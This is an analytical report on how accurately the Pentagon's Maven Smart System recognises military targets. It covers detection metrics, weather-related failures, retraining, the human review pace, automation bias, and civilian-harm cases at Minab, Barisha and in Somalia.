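# How accurately the Pentagon's Maven Smart System identifies military targets

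## How Maven finds targets and how accurate it was reported to be

Project Maven is a US Department of Defense programme that develops artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects of military interest, such as tanks, ships and rocket launchers, in drone video, satellite images and other sensor data. The Pentagon launched it in April 2017, when American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied some of the early AI models, but its employees protested in 2018 and the company let its contract run out the following year (Kraus, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, 2026). Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the Maven Smart System, the software that the military uses to view and act on the results. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened that software to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available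 service-wide*, 2026).

News reports often use "Maven" for both the software and the AI inside it, but the accuracy figures in this section describe only the AI. The AI consists of computer-vision models, programs that learn from labelled pictures to recognise kinds of objects. The Maven Smart System puts their output on a map with other data and passes on users' decisions. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, makes the same distinction. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Project Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that Palantir mainly contributes the map and the workflow, while companies such as Amazon and Microsoft produced the models. Most of what the public knows about the models' accuracy comes from Manson.

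Maven also uses more than one model. Probasco (2024) counted at least 21 companies that had worked on the system in *Building the Tech Coalition*. Users select which models to run, and developers revise the software in 90-day cycles of building and testing. Any accuracy figure therefore applies to particular models at a particular date.

### From image to weapon

Maven looks for targets in images, and its first models worked on drone video. The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters in North Carolina whose units deploy at short notice, later applied the technology to satellite images, which cover far more ground. One exercise in October 2021 covered about 7,200 square kilometres, with thousands of potential targets on ranges from Virginia to Georgia, according to Defense One's *How Well Can AI Pick Targets From Satellite Photos?* (2021). Radar and infrared sensors supply further images.

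A model then examines the image and produces a detection for each object it recognises. A detection consists of a location in the image and a label for the kind of object, such as "tank". Models of this type normally also attach a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, which reflects how closely the pixels resemble the tanks in the training pictures. Unless somebody has checked the scores against results, a score of 0.7 does not mean that seven in ten such detections are right. Whoever configures the software chooses a confidence threshold, the score a detection must reach before users see it.

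Early users in Somalia had trouble at this stage. Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the models treated each frame of video as a separate still and might find an object in one frame but miss it in the next, so the markings flickered on and off. A score that hovers around the threshold would produce this effect. The models were also "picking up everything", and the analysts soon stopped using them. A solid blob marking a person could also hide a weapon on the shoulder that an open box would leave visible.

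Detections that pass the threshold appear on the map. Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (Manson, 2024) describes a demonstration that Manson saw in 2023, which used unclassified satellite images. Yellow boxes marked "points of interest", the military's term for possible targets. Blue boxes marked things not to hit, such as schools, hospitals and friendly forces. A user could have the software box every ship in view and then narrow the search to warships. The map also draws on much more than images. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) puts the number of data feeds at about 179. An analyst who doubts a yellow box may therefore have an intercepted signal or a second image to compare it with, so a model's accuracy on images alone does not measure the accuracy of the whole process.

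People take over from there, though not at every step. Probasco lists the steps the 18th Airborne Corps practises: find potential targets, identify and locate them, filter them down to the lawful ones, prioritise them, assign them to firing units, and fire. Manson explained in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that a tool called Target Workbench helps users pair a target with a weapon and decide the order of strikes. In her reporting from 2023 and 2024, the developers' diagram of the decision cycle showed humans taking part at six points. The Maven Smart System replaced the human at three of them and reduced the human's role to supervision at one. The commander still made the final decision to strike, and the software then sent that decision to the firing unit as a digital message.

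The corps carried out this whole sequence with live ammunition at its base one summer evening in 2020. Manson's 2024 magazine article, whose opening appears in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), describes how an AI program scanned satellite images and marked a decommissioned tank. Soldiers at the command post checked the selection and judged it correct. The system then sent an instruction to fire to a HIMARS, a wheeled rocket launcher, and a rocket destroyed the tank. Manson calls this the first time American soldiers struck a target that an AI program had located and identified.

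Army officers have told the story differently. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, said the first exercise took place in late 2020 and that a Marine missile system hit an inflatable tank standing in the open. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports his account and his statement that the system took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours, to pass the target to the launcher. By 2024, Cogbill said, the same step took under a minute. C4ISRNET's *Army's Scarlet Dragon uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* (2021) dates the first test-fire to December 2020. The accounts may describe separate firings, or one firing that people remember differently. Either way, the exercise showed that the chain from image to rocket worked. It did not establish an error rate, because none of the accounts reports how many other objects the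 model marked that day or how many tanks it missed.

### The figures of February 2024

In Bloomberg's podcast of 28 February 2024, the presenter said that humans at the 18th Airborne Corps can correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven gets "closer to sixty percent". Experts had told Manson that Maven's figure could fall as low as 30% when the image showed snow or cloud cover, or when the model was searching for a new type of object. Most of the military's imagery came from the Middle East, which partly explains the fall.

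*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of Manson's magazine article, gives the same 84% and 60% figures but applies them to "objects". It is safer to read them as applying to tanks, because that is Bloomberg's own wording.

The podcast gives no sample size and almost none of the other details needed to interpret these numbers. If the soldiers and the models had each faced 50 tanks, the 95% margin of error on the 60% would be about 14 percentage points; with 1,000 tanks it would be 3. With 50 tanks, the 24-point gap between soldiers and Maven would probably be too large to be explained by chance, but with only 20 it could plausibly be luck. The podcast reports only that experts had mentioned the 30% figure, not that it came from a test.

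Bloomberg also did not specify the type of image or the time allowed. A tank that fills much of a drone's video frame is far easier to identify than one that covers a few pixels of a satellite picture, and a soldier will do better with ten minutes per image than with ten seconds. It is unclear whether the soldiers and the models worked on the same images, and whether they had to search a wide scene for tanks or only name an object somebody had already picked out.

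The human accuracy figure deserves as much caution as the machine's. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled for years to test its models, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Team members also objected to the comparison itself, because they saw the models' purpose as searching more territory than any group of people could and flagging objects for a human to check. The 84% recognition rate for tanks covers only the images analysts examine, and doesn't account for tanks in the thousands of images that nobody opens.

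Bloomberg's most important omissions were the models' confidence threshold and whether anyone had counted false alarms.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

A false alarm is a detection where no object of the named kind exists, for instance a "tank" that is really a lorry. Engineers who test detection models keep false alarms and missed objects apart, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. For tanks, the standard measures are:

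- Recall = tanks the model found ÷ all tanks present
- Precision = correct "tank" detections ÷ all "tank" detections
- False-alarm rate = other objects marked as tanks ÷ all other objects present

"Correctly identify a tank about 60% of the time" sounds most like recall, meaning that the model finds about 60 of every 100 real tanks. Recall is calculated only from real tanks, so it doesn't measure how often the model mistakes other objects for tanks.

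An invented example shows the difference. Suppose an area holds 50 tanks and 950 other objects, such as lorries, buses, sheds and rocks, and 2% of the other objects, or 19, set off a false alarm. The table applies Bloomberg's three percentages as if they were recall.

| Recall | Tanks found | Tanks missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 42 | 8 | 19 | 42 ÷ 61 = 69% |
| 60% | 30 | 20 | 19 | 30 ÷ 49 = 61% |
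| 30% | 15 | 35 | 19 | 15 ÷ 34 = 44% |

In the last row, most of the boxes on the map are wrong because the model finds fewer tanks, although it marks no more harmless objects than before. The 2% rate is an assumption, as is keeping it the same in every row. Soldiers and models probably differ in how often they mistake a lorry for a tank, and snow may change that rate as well as recall.

Precision also depends on how rare tanks are. If the same area held 5 tanks instead of 50, a model with 60% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate would find 3 of them along with about 20 false alarms, so only 13% of its detections would be right. Most of what a model examines in a satellite search is not a target, so its precision would be lower there than on a training range crowded with old tanks.

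Maven's score is also hard to interpret because Bloomberg did not report the threshold. Lowering it makes the model accept weaker detections, so it finds more tanks but raises more false alarms. On the same images of the invented area, the same model might find 42 tanks and raise 95 false alarms at a low threshold, for a recall of 84% and a precision of 31%. At a high threshold, it might find 15 tanks and raise 2 false alarms, for a recall of 30% and a precision of 88%. Maven's 60% against the soldiers' 84% may therefore reflect weaker recognition, a high threshold, or both.

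The 60% could also be precision rather than recall, in which case four in ten of Maven's tank detections would be wrong and the number of missed tanks would be unknown. Or it could be overall accuracy, the share of all objects that the model sorts correctly, but this is a poor measure when targets are rare. In the example, a program that never marked anything would sort 950 of the 1,000 objects correctly and score 95%.

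One figure from Project Maven's early days resembles precision. Kraus, summarising Manson's book, writes that the models' detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, which means a precision below 50%. This figure is for the first generation of models, which went into use at the end of 2017, and it cannot be combined with the 60% figure from 2024. It does show that false alarms were a practical problem. Manson told Texas Public Radio that the early models had mistaken trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus.

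Even precision counts all false alarms alike, although mistaking a rock for a tank may only waste a rocket, while mistaking a bus for one may kill its passengers. To learn how often a model marks civilian objects as targets, testers would have to show it many civilian vehicles and buildings, in the places and weather where the military means to use it, and count how many it marked as targets. Bloomberg's percentages don't include such a count. If they are recall, the 30% in snow and cloud means that the model misses seven tanks in ten, but the rate at which it marks buses as targets in that weather could be higher than in the desert, lower or the same.

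## Why recognition fails in snow, cloud, vegetation and unfamiliar regions

Experts told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy could fall from about 60% to 30% in snow or cloud. All kinds of computer-vision models show similar drops. A common cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use.

During training, developers give a model thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around each tank. The model predicts where the tanks are, and the training program adjusts the model's internal settings to bring its predictions closer to the boxes. Because nobody defines a tank for the model, it comes to rely on whatever pixel patterns separated tanks from everything else in those images. In desert footage, these might be a dark, straight-edged shape with a hard shadow, surrounded by plain, pale sand.

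When the same tank is in a snowy field, snow on the hull breaks up its outline and makes it nearly as pale as the ground. An overcast sky removes its shadow. The model's confidence score falls, and if it drops below the confidence threshold, the tank never appears on the map. A dark rock on white ground may resemble the desert tanks more closely than the real tank does and cause a false alarm. A new viewing angle or an unfamiliar type of vehicle can cause the same errors in perfect weather, because it changes the outline.

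In *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025), a study of object detection in drone images, every detector compared missed the buses in one scene with snow and fog, because the snow on them made them look too different from the buses in the training data. Vegetation changes the background as well as the object. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of spotting small drones in flight, compares footage from the same fixed cameras in summer and winter. Trees cluttered the background and reduced the contrast between the drone and its surroundings, and they looked quite different after losing their leaves.

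### Hidden tanks and unfamiliar tanks

If thick cloud hides a tank from a satellite's camera, neither a model nor a soldier can find it in the image, and retraining the model won't help. A model misses a tank in plain view on snow only because its training images included few like it, and this is where retraining helps most. Haze and thin tree cover blur or hide only part of a vehicle, so retraining may help somewhat.

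Recall, the share of real tanks that the model finds, depends on both:

Recall = share of tanks visible in the images × share of visible tanks the model finds

If cloud hides half the tanks in an area and a model finds 60% of the visible ones, its recall is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, even though it recognises visible tanks as well as before. Recall is also 30% if snow leaves every tank in view but the model recognises only 30% of them. Retraining could bring recall in snow back to 60% or higher, but recall under the cloud can't exceed 50% for any model because half the tanks are hidden.

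Bloomberg's 30% figure covers snow, cloud and new types of object, so it could reflect any of these problems or a mixture. It also depends on whether the people who produced it counted tanks that were completely hidden by cloud.

### What researchers have measured

Researchers have only recently begun to test aerial detectors systematically in bad weather. According to *AegisBench* (2026), a study of models that search for missing people from the air, earlier studies in that field tested models almost entirely in clear conditions.

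Two studies from 2025 report mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds. Unlike Bloomberg's figures, this score doesn't depend on where somebody set the threshold. A score of 60 does not mean that 60% of detections are right.

*Enhancing Vehicle Detection under Adverse Weather Conditions with Contrastive Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used drone video of vehicles in northern Sweden, with up to 10 cm of fresh snow on the ground. The researchers trained YOLO11n, a detector small enough to run on a drone, on three videos and tested it on two others. It found only 49% of the vehicles in the test videos, even though the training videos also showed snow.

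The team then added a second network trained on unlabelled footage from the same dataset. A program made two copies of each image with different colours and blur. It adjusted the network until it produced similar descriptions of the same spot in both copies and different descriptions of different spots. The network could adapt to local snow and trees this way without anyone drawing boxes on the images.

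| Test footage | Detector | Precision | Recall | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two videos, light and deeper snow | YOLO11n | 74% | 49% | 61.3 |
| Two videos, light and deeper snow | With unlabelled footage | 76% | 63% | 70.2 |
| One video, 5–10 cm of fresh snow | YOLO11n | 54% | 45% | 46.6 |
| One video, 5–10 cm of fresh snow | With unlabelled footage | 65% | 56% | 58.2 |

The extra training footage did not change the test images, so the vehicles it helped to find must already have been visible. Those misses came from unfamiliarity or too little training. The choice of model also mattered, since an earlier detector of a different design had found 70% of vehicles in the same two videos. The study has no snow-free comparison, so it cannot show how many misses the snow itself caused. The article's text gives the gain on the single video as 2.8%, but its results table shows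 11.6 points.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) altered clear aerial and satellite images by computer in *REOBench* and measured how far each model's score fell. ScaleMAE's score dropped from 70.2 to 66.0 under simulated cloud and to 66.1 under simulated haze. It fell further, to 53.1, when the apparent size of objects changed, as it would with a change of altitude.

The small loss under cloud is weak evidence about tanks, because the test images include airports and stadiums as well as vehicles, and a patch of cloud that hides a car leaves most of an airport in view. Neither study measured the effect of camouflage nets or dense tree cover, which matter more when an army is trying to hide.

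### What radar and infrared add

Other sensors can capture some of what an ordinary camera misses. Radar sends out radio pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through most cloud. But its images look very different from photographs. Metal edges appear as bright points, grainy speckle covers the scene, and the same tank looks different from each side. Leaves scatter the short wavelengths that give the sharpest radar images. Longer wavelengths pass through a canopy but show less detail.

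Infrared cameras record heat, so a running engine stands out against snow even in darkness. But a tank that has stood idle for hours may be nearly as cold as the ground around it, and thick cloud blocks infrared much as it blocks visible light. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and snowflakes interfere by sending back echoes. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026), a study of lidar object detection, used two datasets and found that filtering out those echoes was essential in the one with heavier snow noise but made less difference in the other.

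Combining sensors can help because they rarely fail in the same way. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites research in which combining sensor types improved detection in fog and other bad weather that was absent from the model's training data. It also cites driving research in which training detectors on foggy images helped more than removing the fog from images before detection.

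Project Maven planned to move beyond video. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, written soon after the first deployment, mentions radar as a later step. A model trained on photographs cannot simply switch to radar, because changing the sensor is itself a distribution shift, and each sensor needs its own labelled images.

### Wrong and confident

In an Air Force experiment that did not test Maven, a targeting model performed poorly after such a change. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports the account that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, gave in 2021. The model first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The model was right about 25% of the time,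 but it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is correct. Of 100 detections that a calibrated model scores at 0.9, about 90 are correct. If Simpson's percentages describe detections scored at 0.9, only about 25 of every 100 were correct. A user who had set the confidence threshold at 0.8 would have seen all 100, including the roughly 75 mistakes.

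Wrong answers that score as highly as right ones are a worse problem than the snowy tank whose score falls below the threshold. Users can lower the threshold to detect the tank if they accept more false alarms, but no threshold can separate right and wrong answers that score the same. Developers can correct the scores by checking them against known results, but this requires labelled images from the new conditions, which they lacked to begin with.

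Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot cited in the article, traces such failures to training sets with too many images from one sensor or viewpoint. Simpson gave no sample size. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the experiment cannot show which change did the most harm. Manson's accounts of Maven give accuracy percentages without the matching confidence scores, so it is unclear whether Maven's models were also confidently wrong in snow or merely failed to mark the tanks.

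### Maven's record from 2017 to Ukraine

Maven's first reported results came from trials in December 2017, when its models analysed video from a small ScanEagle drone at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that the models correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% of the time just over a week into the trials, after a handful of software updates.

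Developers had adapted the models to one drone's video in one place, so the improvement would not necessarily carry over elsewhere. In early use in Somalia, where the boxes flickered on and off, more than half of the detections were wrong. That figure and the 80% may measure different things, because neither report defines its measure precisely.

Vegetation caused some of the early models' errors, such as marking trees as people. But during a live American raid, a model marked someone hiding in the bushes whom Kraus says none of the human screeners had seen. Some of the person must have been visible in the video, and the model processed every part of every frame, while people could look at only one part at a time.

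The episode won over some sceptics inside the project, according to Manson's interview with Hendrix. But it doesn't show that the models were good at finding people in vegetation, because a model that marks almost everything, as these did at first, will sometimes mark a person whom everyone else has missed. A fair test would count the people the models missed and the bushes they marked. Manson said the technology remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

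The Philippines was a clearer case of unfamiliar surroundings. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models had a 70% success rate in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, where the background behind people was dense jungle instead of yellow dust. Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different too. Jungle also hides people from the camera, which may explain some of the 40-point fall.

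When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models had to process snow, Russian tanks and a new landscape all at once. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The models also could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. Labeling a wreck a "tank" may be correct, but it is useless for judging whether a strike worked and could send a second rocket at a vehicle that is already destroyed.

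The Americans gathered more satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and asked Microsoft and Amazon for better models. Manson told Bateman that the companies retrained the models overnight. That may have been only one round of retraining, because she told The Wire China that scores "started to come back up" and that this "took time". According to Kraus, the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly passing possible targets to Ukraine by May.

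The recovery suggests that many of the missed tanks had been visible, since retraining cannot reveal a tank hidden by cloud. But Ukraine's snow melts in spring, which may explain some of the improvement, and Manson does not compare the old and new models on the same winter images.

### Why retraining takes so much labelling

Retraining requires labelled images, which are expensive. A single model might need 10,000, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Project Maven could not use much of the military's old stored drone video because it was incompatible with the current systems. The team first asked service members to volunteer as labellers, but their work was inconsistent, and some grew so fed up that they wrote expletives on the images. Commercial firms then took over, with varying success. Manson told The Wire China that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the Pentagon's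 agency for satellite imagery and mapping, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, writes that labels for targeting also need continual updates as armies introduce new variants and camouflage. An analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, she explains, while someone choosing targets may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, two Russian designs. Developers also need images of things that are not targets, because without enough pictures of lorries, a model is unlikely to learn to tell them from tanks. Secrecy rules often prevent companies from seeing the images they need to retrain their models.

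Pierson, a former head of analysis at NGA, still considers the technology mature and blames its slow adoption on institutions. Her argument is strongest for detecting change over wide areas and following known objects, where a person can check whatever the model flags. It is weaker for the opening days of a war in a new region, where the secrecy rules and slow approvals she describes would keep the models inaccurate by delaying the images and updates needed to improve them.

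Collecting images in advance can shorten that delay. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and the resulting models learned to recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite an enormous amount of data. Sea spray on a single camera lens could interrupt tracking, and more labelled images of ships would not restore the blocked view.

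### What officials have published since 2024

NGA has run the part of Maven that analyses images since December 2022, and officials have published more about its speed and management than about its accuracy. In May, Breaking Defense (2025) quoted the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as saying that Maven had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it "from hours to minutes" for one unit in an exercise. A faster process can also speed up action on wrong detections.

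The agency has also begun to check models before analysts rely on them. DefenseScoop (2024) reported on a pilot programme to accredit computer-vision models, and ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) describes a 90-day process in which companies can have their models validated. Neither report gives a pass mark or any results.

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that the Pentagon had at first funded Maven without well-defined requirements so that it could get the system quickly. NGA officials told the auditors that they were now adding metrics and requirements for model performance before awarding follow-on contracts. The report does not give the level of accuracy they require.

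The inspectors general of NGA and the Pentagon completed a joint evaluation of Maven in February 2026. They found "significant progress" in bringing Maven into NGA's operations but no formal process for prioritising and standardising its AI capabilities, according to the public summary in the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The summary contains no accuracy figure. The full evaluation is classified, and the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) offers no redacted version. In June the Pentagon's inspector general announced a follow-up on open AI recommendations, including those from the Maven evaluation (Department of War OIG, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, 2026).

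Neither GAO nor the public summary cites an accuracy result from the Pentagon's operational test office. Without a newer figure, there are only the 60% and 30% from February 2024, which are too old to show how Maven performs now. If developers have kept to their 90-day cycles, they have revised the software about eleven times since then. The models may now be much better at finding tanks in Ukrainian snow but still do badly in a region whose images nobody has labelled.

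## What human reviewers can correct at the pace of real strikes

A person still has to approve a target before anyone fires, however accurate Maven is. That person must establish that the model has labelled the object correctly, that the military may lawfully attack it, and that the information is still current. Recognition accuracy measures only the first of these. The model may correctly label a vehicle as a lorry, but the lorry could be carrying rockets or refugees, and it may have driven away since the satellite passed over.

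The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* explains. Armed forces must also take constant care to spare civilians and use every feasible precaution, a duty that Just Security traces to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and to customary law. Meeting that duty can take much longer than recognising an object, because an analyst may need to watch who enters a building or ask another agency what the building is for.

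### From two minutes to 45 seconds

In Manson's 2024 magazine article, one targeting officer estimated that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. Kraus quotes an officer who said "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession.

Some of the 75 seconds saved may be time once spent on clerical work. An officer who no longer has to copy coordinates from one program to another can approve targets faster while examining the images for just as long. The estimate alone doesn't show how long the officer examined each image or how many detections he rejected.

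During the war in Ukraine, the 18th Airborne Corps passed 70 targets to Ukrainian forces with Maven's help on some days, and 267 on its busiest day, according to Kraus. One officer could approve 267 targets in about 3 hours 20 minutes at 45 seconds each, or in almost nine hours at two minutes each. Manson told Bateman that the Ukrainians sometimes acted within seconds of the Americans finding something, which left little time to check it again.

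In the hypothetical area of 1,000 objects, the model with 60% recall marked 49 objects as tanks, and 19 of those were false alarms. If a reviewer approves all 30 real tanks and rejects 90% of the false alarms, about 2 false alarms get through, and 6% of the approved targets are wrong. If the reviewer rejects only 70% of the false alarms, about 6 get through, and 17% of the approved targets are wrong. A reviewer who checks only detections never sees the 20 tanks the model missed, so can't correct those errors.

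Working faster can let more false alarms through because the reviewer examines more detections each hour and may reject a smaller share of the false ones. Suppose a reviewer rejects 90% of false alarms when spending two minutes on each detection, but only 70% when spending 45 seconds. In an hour at the slower pace, the reviewer examines 30 detections, about 12 of them false, and lets about 1 false alarm through. At the faster pace, the reviewer examines 80 detections, about 31 of them false, and lets about 9 through. The drop from 90% to 70% is an assumption, but even without it, the faster reviewer would let about 3 false alarms through each hour.

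The rejection rate also depends on what the reviewer can see. If snow leads the model to label a lorry as a tank, a person studying the same image may make the same mistake. Other data on the map may reveal the error, but the reviewer has little time to open them in 45 seconds.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It differs from running out of time because people may defer to a machine even when they could have found the right answer themselves.

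Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect using medical images in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong on purpose.

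| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

A reviewer who rejected false tank detections at the rates in the last column would let through between 10 and 15 of the 19. That is far more than the 2 or 6 in the example, but the comparison is rough. Choosing among several grades of suspicion is harder than deciding whether something is a tank, and the radiologists would have misjudged some of the images even without a suggestion. The result is stronger evidence that experience helps but doesn't remove the problem.

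In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change it. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and that bias levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public under no threat, so the study does not establish how often a trained targeting officer would defer to Maven.

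Training matters more as the software spreads, because many of the new users will have had less practice than the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's models had reached more than 60 sites in 2018. All the armed services and the Coast Guard now use Maven, according to Kraus, and NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in spring 2025.

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. According to Manson, US Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, struck the first day's 1,000 targets alone. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials as saying the Pentagon relied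 on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. A commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

"Supported" can describe different uses of the software. It may only have matched a bomber to a naval base that had been on a target list for years, or its computer-vision model may have found a missile launcher on the move. Manson told Bateman that many targets were probably like the launcher, either moving or not chosen in advance. The published totals don't count these targets separately, so we can't tell how many of the 13,000 were first detected by a model.

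The software also included Anthropic's Claude, a large language model that works mainly with text and can summarise intelligence reports or rank a list of targets. The Decoder, a technology news site, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Manson said language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding targets through computer vision. Both accounts can be true if Claude drew its suggestions from reports and existing lists. The 60% and 30% figures for recognising tanks do not apply to that work, which can go wrong in other ways, such as by repeating an outdated entry.

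A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but the time spent reviewing each one depends on how many people shared the work. Ten officers on duty around the clock could have given each target 14 minutes, and planners had probably reviewed many of the targets before the war. We therefore can't tell from the strike count alone whether people checked the targets properly. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them might have been unable to keep up.

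### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, an official told NPR (Michigan Public, 2026).

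The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. The New York Times (2026) examined satellite images and found that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. Workers had removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had flagged the changes in 2019 but the note never reached the strike's planners.

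More accurate image recognition would not have corrected this error. Given an image from 2013, even a perfect model would have classified the school as a building inside a military compound, which was correct at the time. The map can mark schools as places not to hit, but only if someone has entered them as schools.

A reviewer with a recent image or the 2019 note, and enough time to look at it, could have caught the mistake. Software could have helped by comparing old and new images and flagging the fence and the sports field, but only with a current image and a person free to follow up the warning. Michigan Public reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dramatically scaled back the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent such strikes.

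Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the strike on an Iranian school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a September 2026 Bloomberg report that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also found that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. David Petraeus, a retired Army general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. A Lawfare article argues that the Pentagon's process for selecting targets was at fault, whether or not it used AI.

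These accounts are compatible. Maven could have recommended the site because the Defense Intelligence Agency's label was wrong, and a person could then have approved the recommendation without checking the label. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so Maven's exact role is still uncertain. There is much stronger evidence that the intelligence was outdated, both from the satellite images and from officials who spoke to several news organisations.

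### The vehicle at Barisha

In an earlier strike, a correct detection led to civilian deaths. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance focused on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the Airwars investigation, takes this account of Maven's role from Manson's book.

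A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was judging the people inside to be a threat, which a model with higher recall would not have prevented. Without the detection, the car might have passed unnoticed. Finding more vehicles puts more civilians at risk unless reviewers can also tell who is inside, and during a night raid they may have had only moments to do so.

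### Strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi also looked for a pattern across many strikes by comparing Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia from the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those from the two years after. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept version, and the last row is calculated from them.

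| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 39 deaths per 100 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, but that rise could be chance, since it rests on roughly 9 such strikes in the earlier period and a little over 30 in the later one.

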